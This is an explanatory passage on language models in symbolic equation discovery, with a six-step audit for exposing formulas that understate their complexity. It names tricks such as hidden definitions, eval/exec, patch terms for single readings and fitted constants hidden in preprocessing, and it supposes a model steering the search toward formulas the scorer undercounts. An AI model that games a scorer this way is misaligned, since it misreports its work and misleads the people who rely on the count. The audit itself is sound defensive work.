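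A language model can help with a search without judging the results. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model choose PySR's settings from a fixed set of operators, while a separate program scores the formulas on training and validation data. They argue that this makes the model's judgment less likely to override the numerical results. The model can still steer the search towards formulas whose complexity the scorer undercounts.

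### An audit for outsiders

An outsider can audit a formula without knowing how the system found it or whether it meant to hide anything. The auditor needs the published rules, the raw data, and every definition and script behind the formula. For example, a made-up submission for the damped oscillation might be y = h(x, z), with a reported node count of 3.

1. Expand every definition. Here h(x, z) turns out to be 511.8263·z + 37.2·exp(−10·(x − 41)²), which has 13 nodes. The auditor should also reject code that can hide a calculation, such as eval and exec. Google Cloud recommends an automatic check of the syntax tree for this.

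2. Round each constant to three or four digits. Changing 511.8263 to 511.8 makes no visible difference. A large jump in the error would call for a closer look at that constant.

3. Refit the constants to the original data, starting from slightly different values. An optimiser should return to nearly the same constants for an ordinary law. It will usually fail to recover a lookup constant.

4. Count the branches, including disguised ones, by deleting each term in turn. Without the exponential term, only the prediction for reading 41 changes, so this term is a patch. Removing it leaves 511.8·z, with 3 nodes.

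5. Trace every input back to a measurement. The preparation script computes z as exp(−0.0214·x)·cos(0.628319·x), with both numbers fitted to the readings. Substituting this for z gives 11 nodes and three fitted constants. Two of those constants have only now come to light, so the auditor repeats steps 2 and 3. Google Cloud also suggests comparing the code outside the permitted area with the original and running the program twice to see whether the outputs agree. Its warning about programs that finish within microseconds is less useful here, because an honest 11-node formula is just as fast.

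6. Predict new data. The auditor runs the cleaned formula on a separate machine, gives it only the raw times, and compares its predictions with readings that nobody has used for scoring before. If the typical error is close to the instrument's noise of two levels, the auditor can accept the law and correct its node count from 3 to 11.
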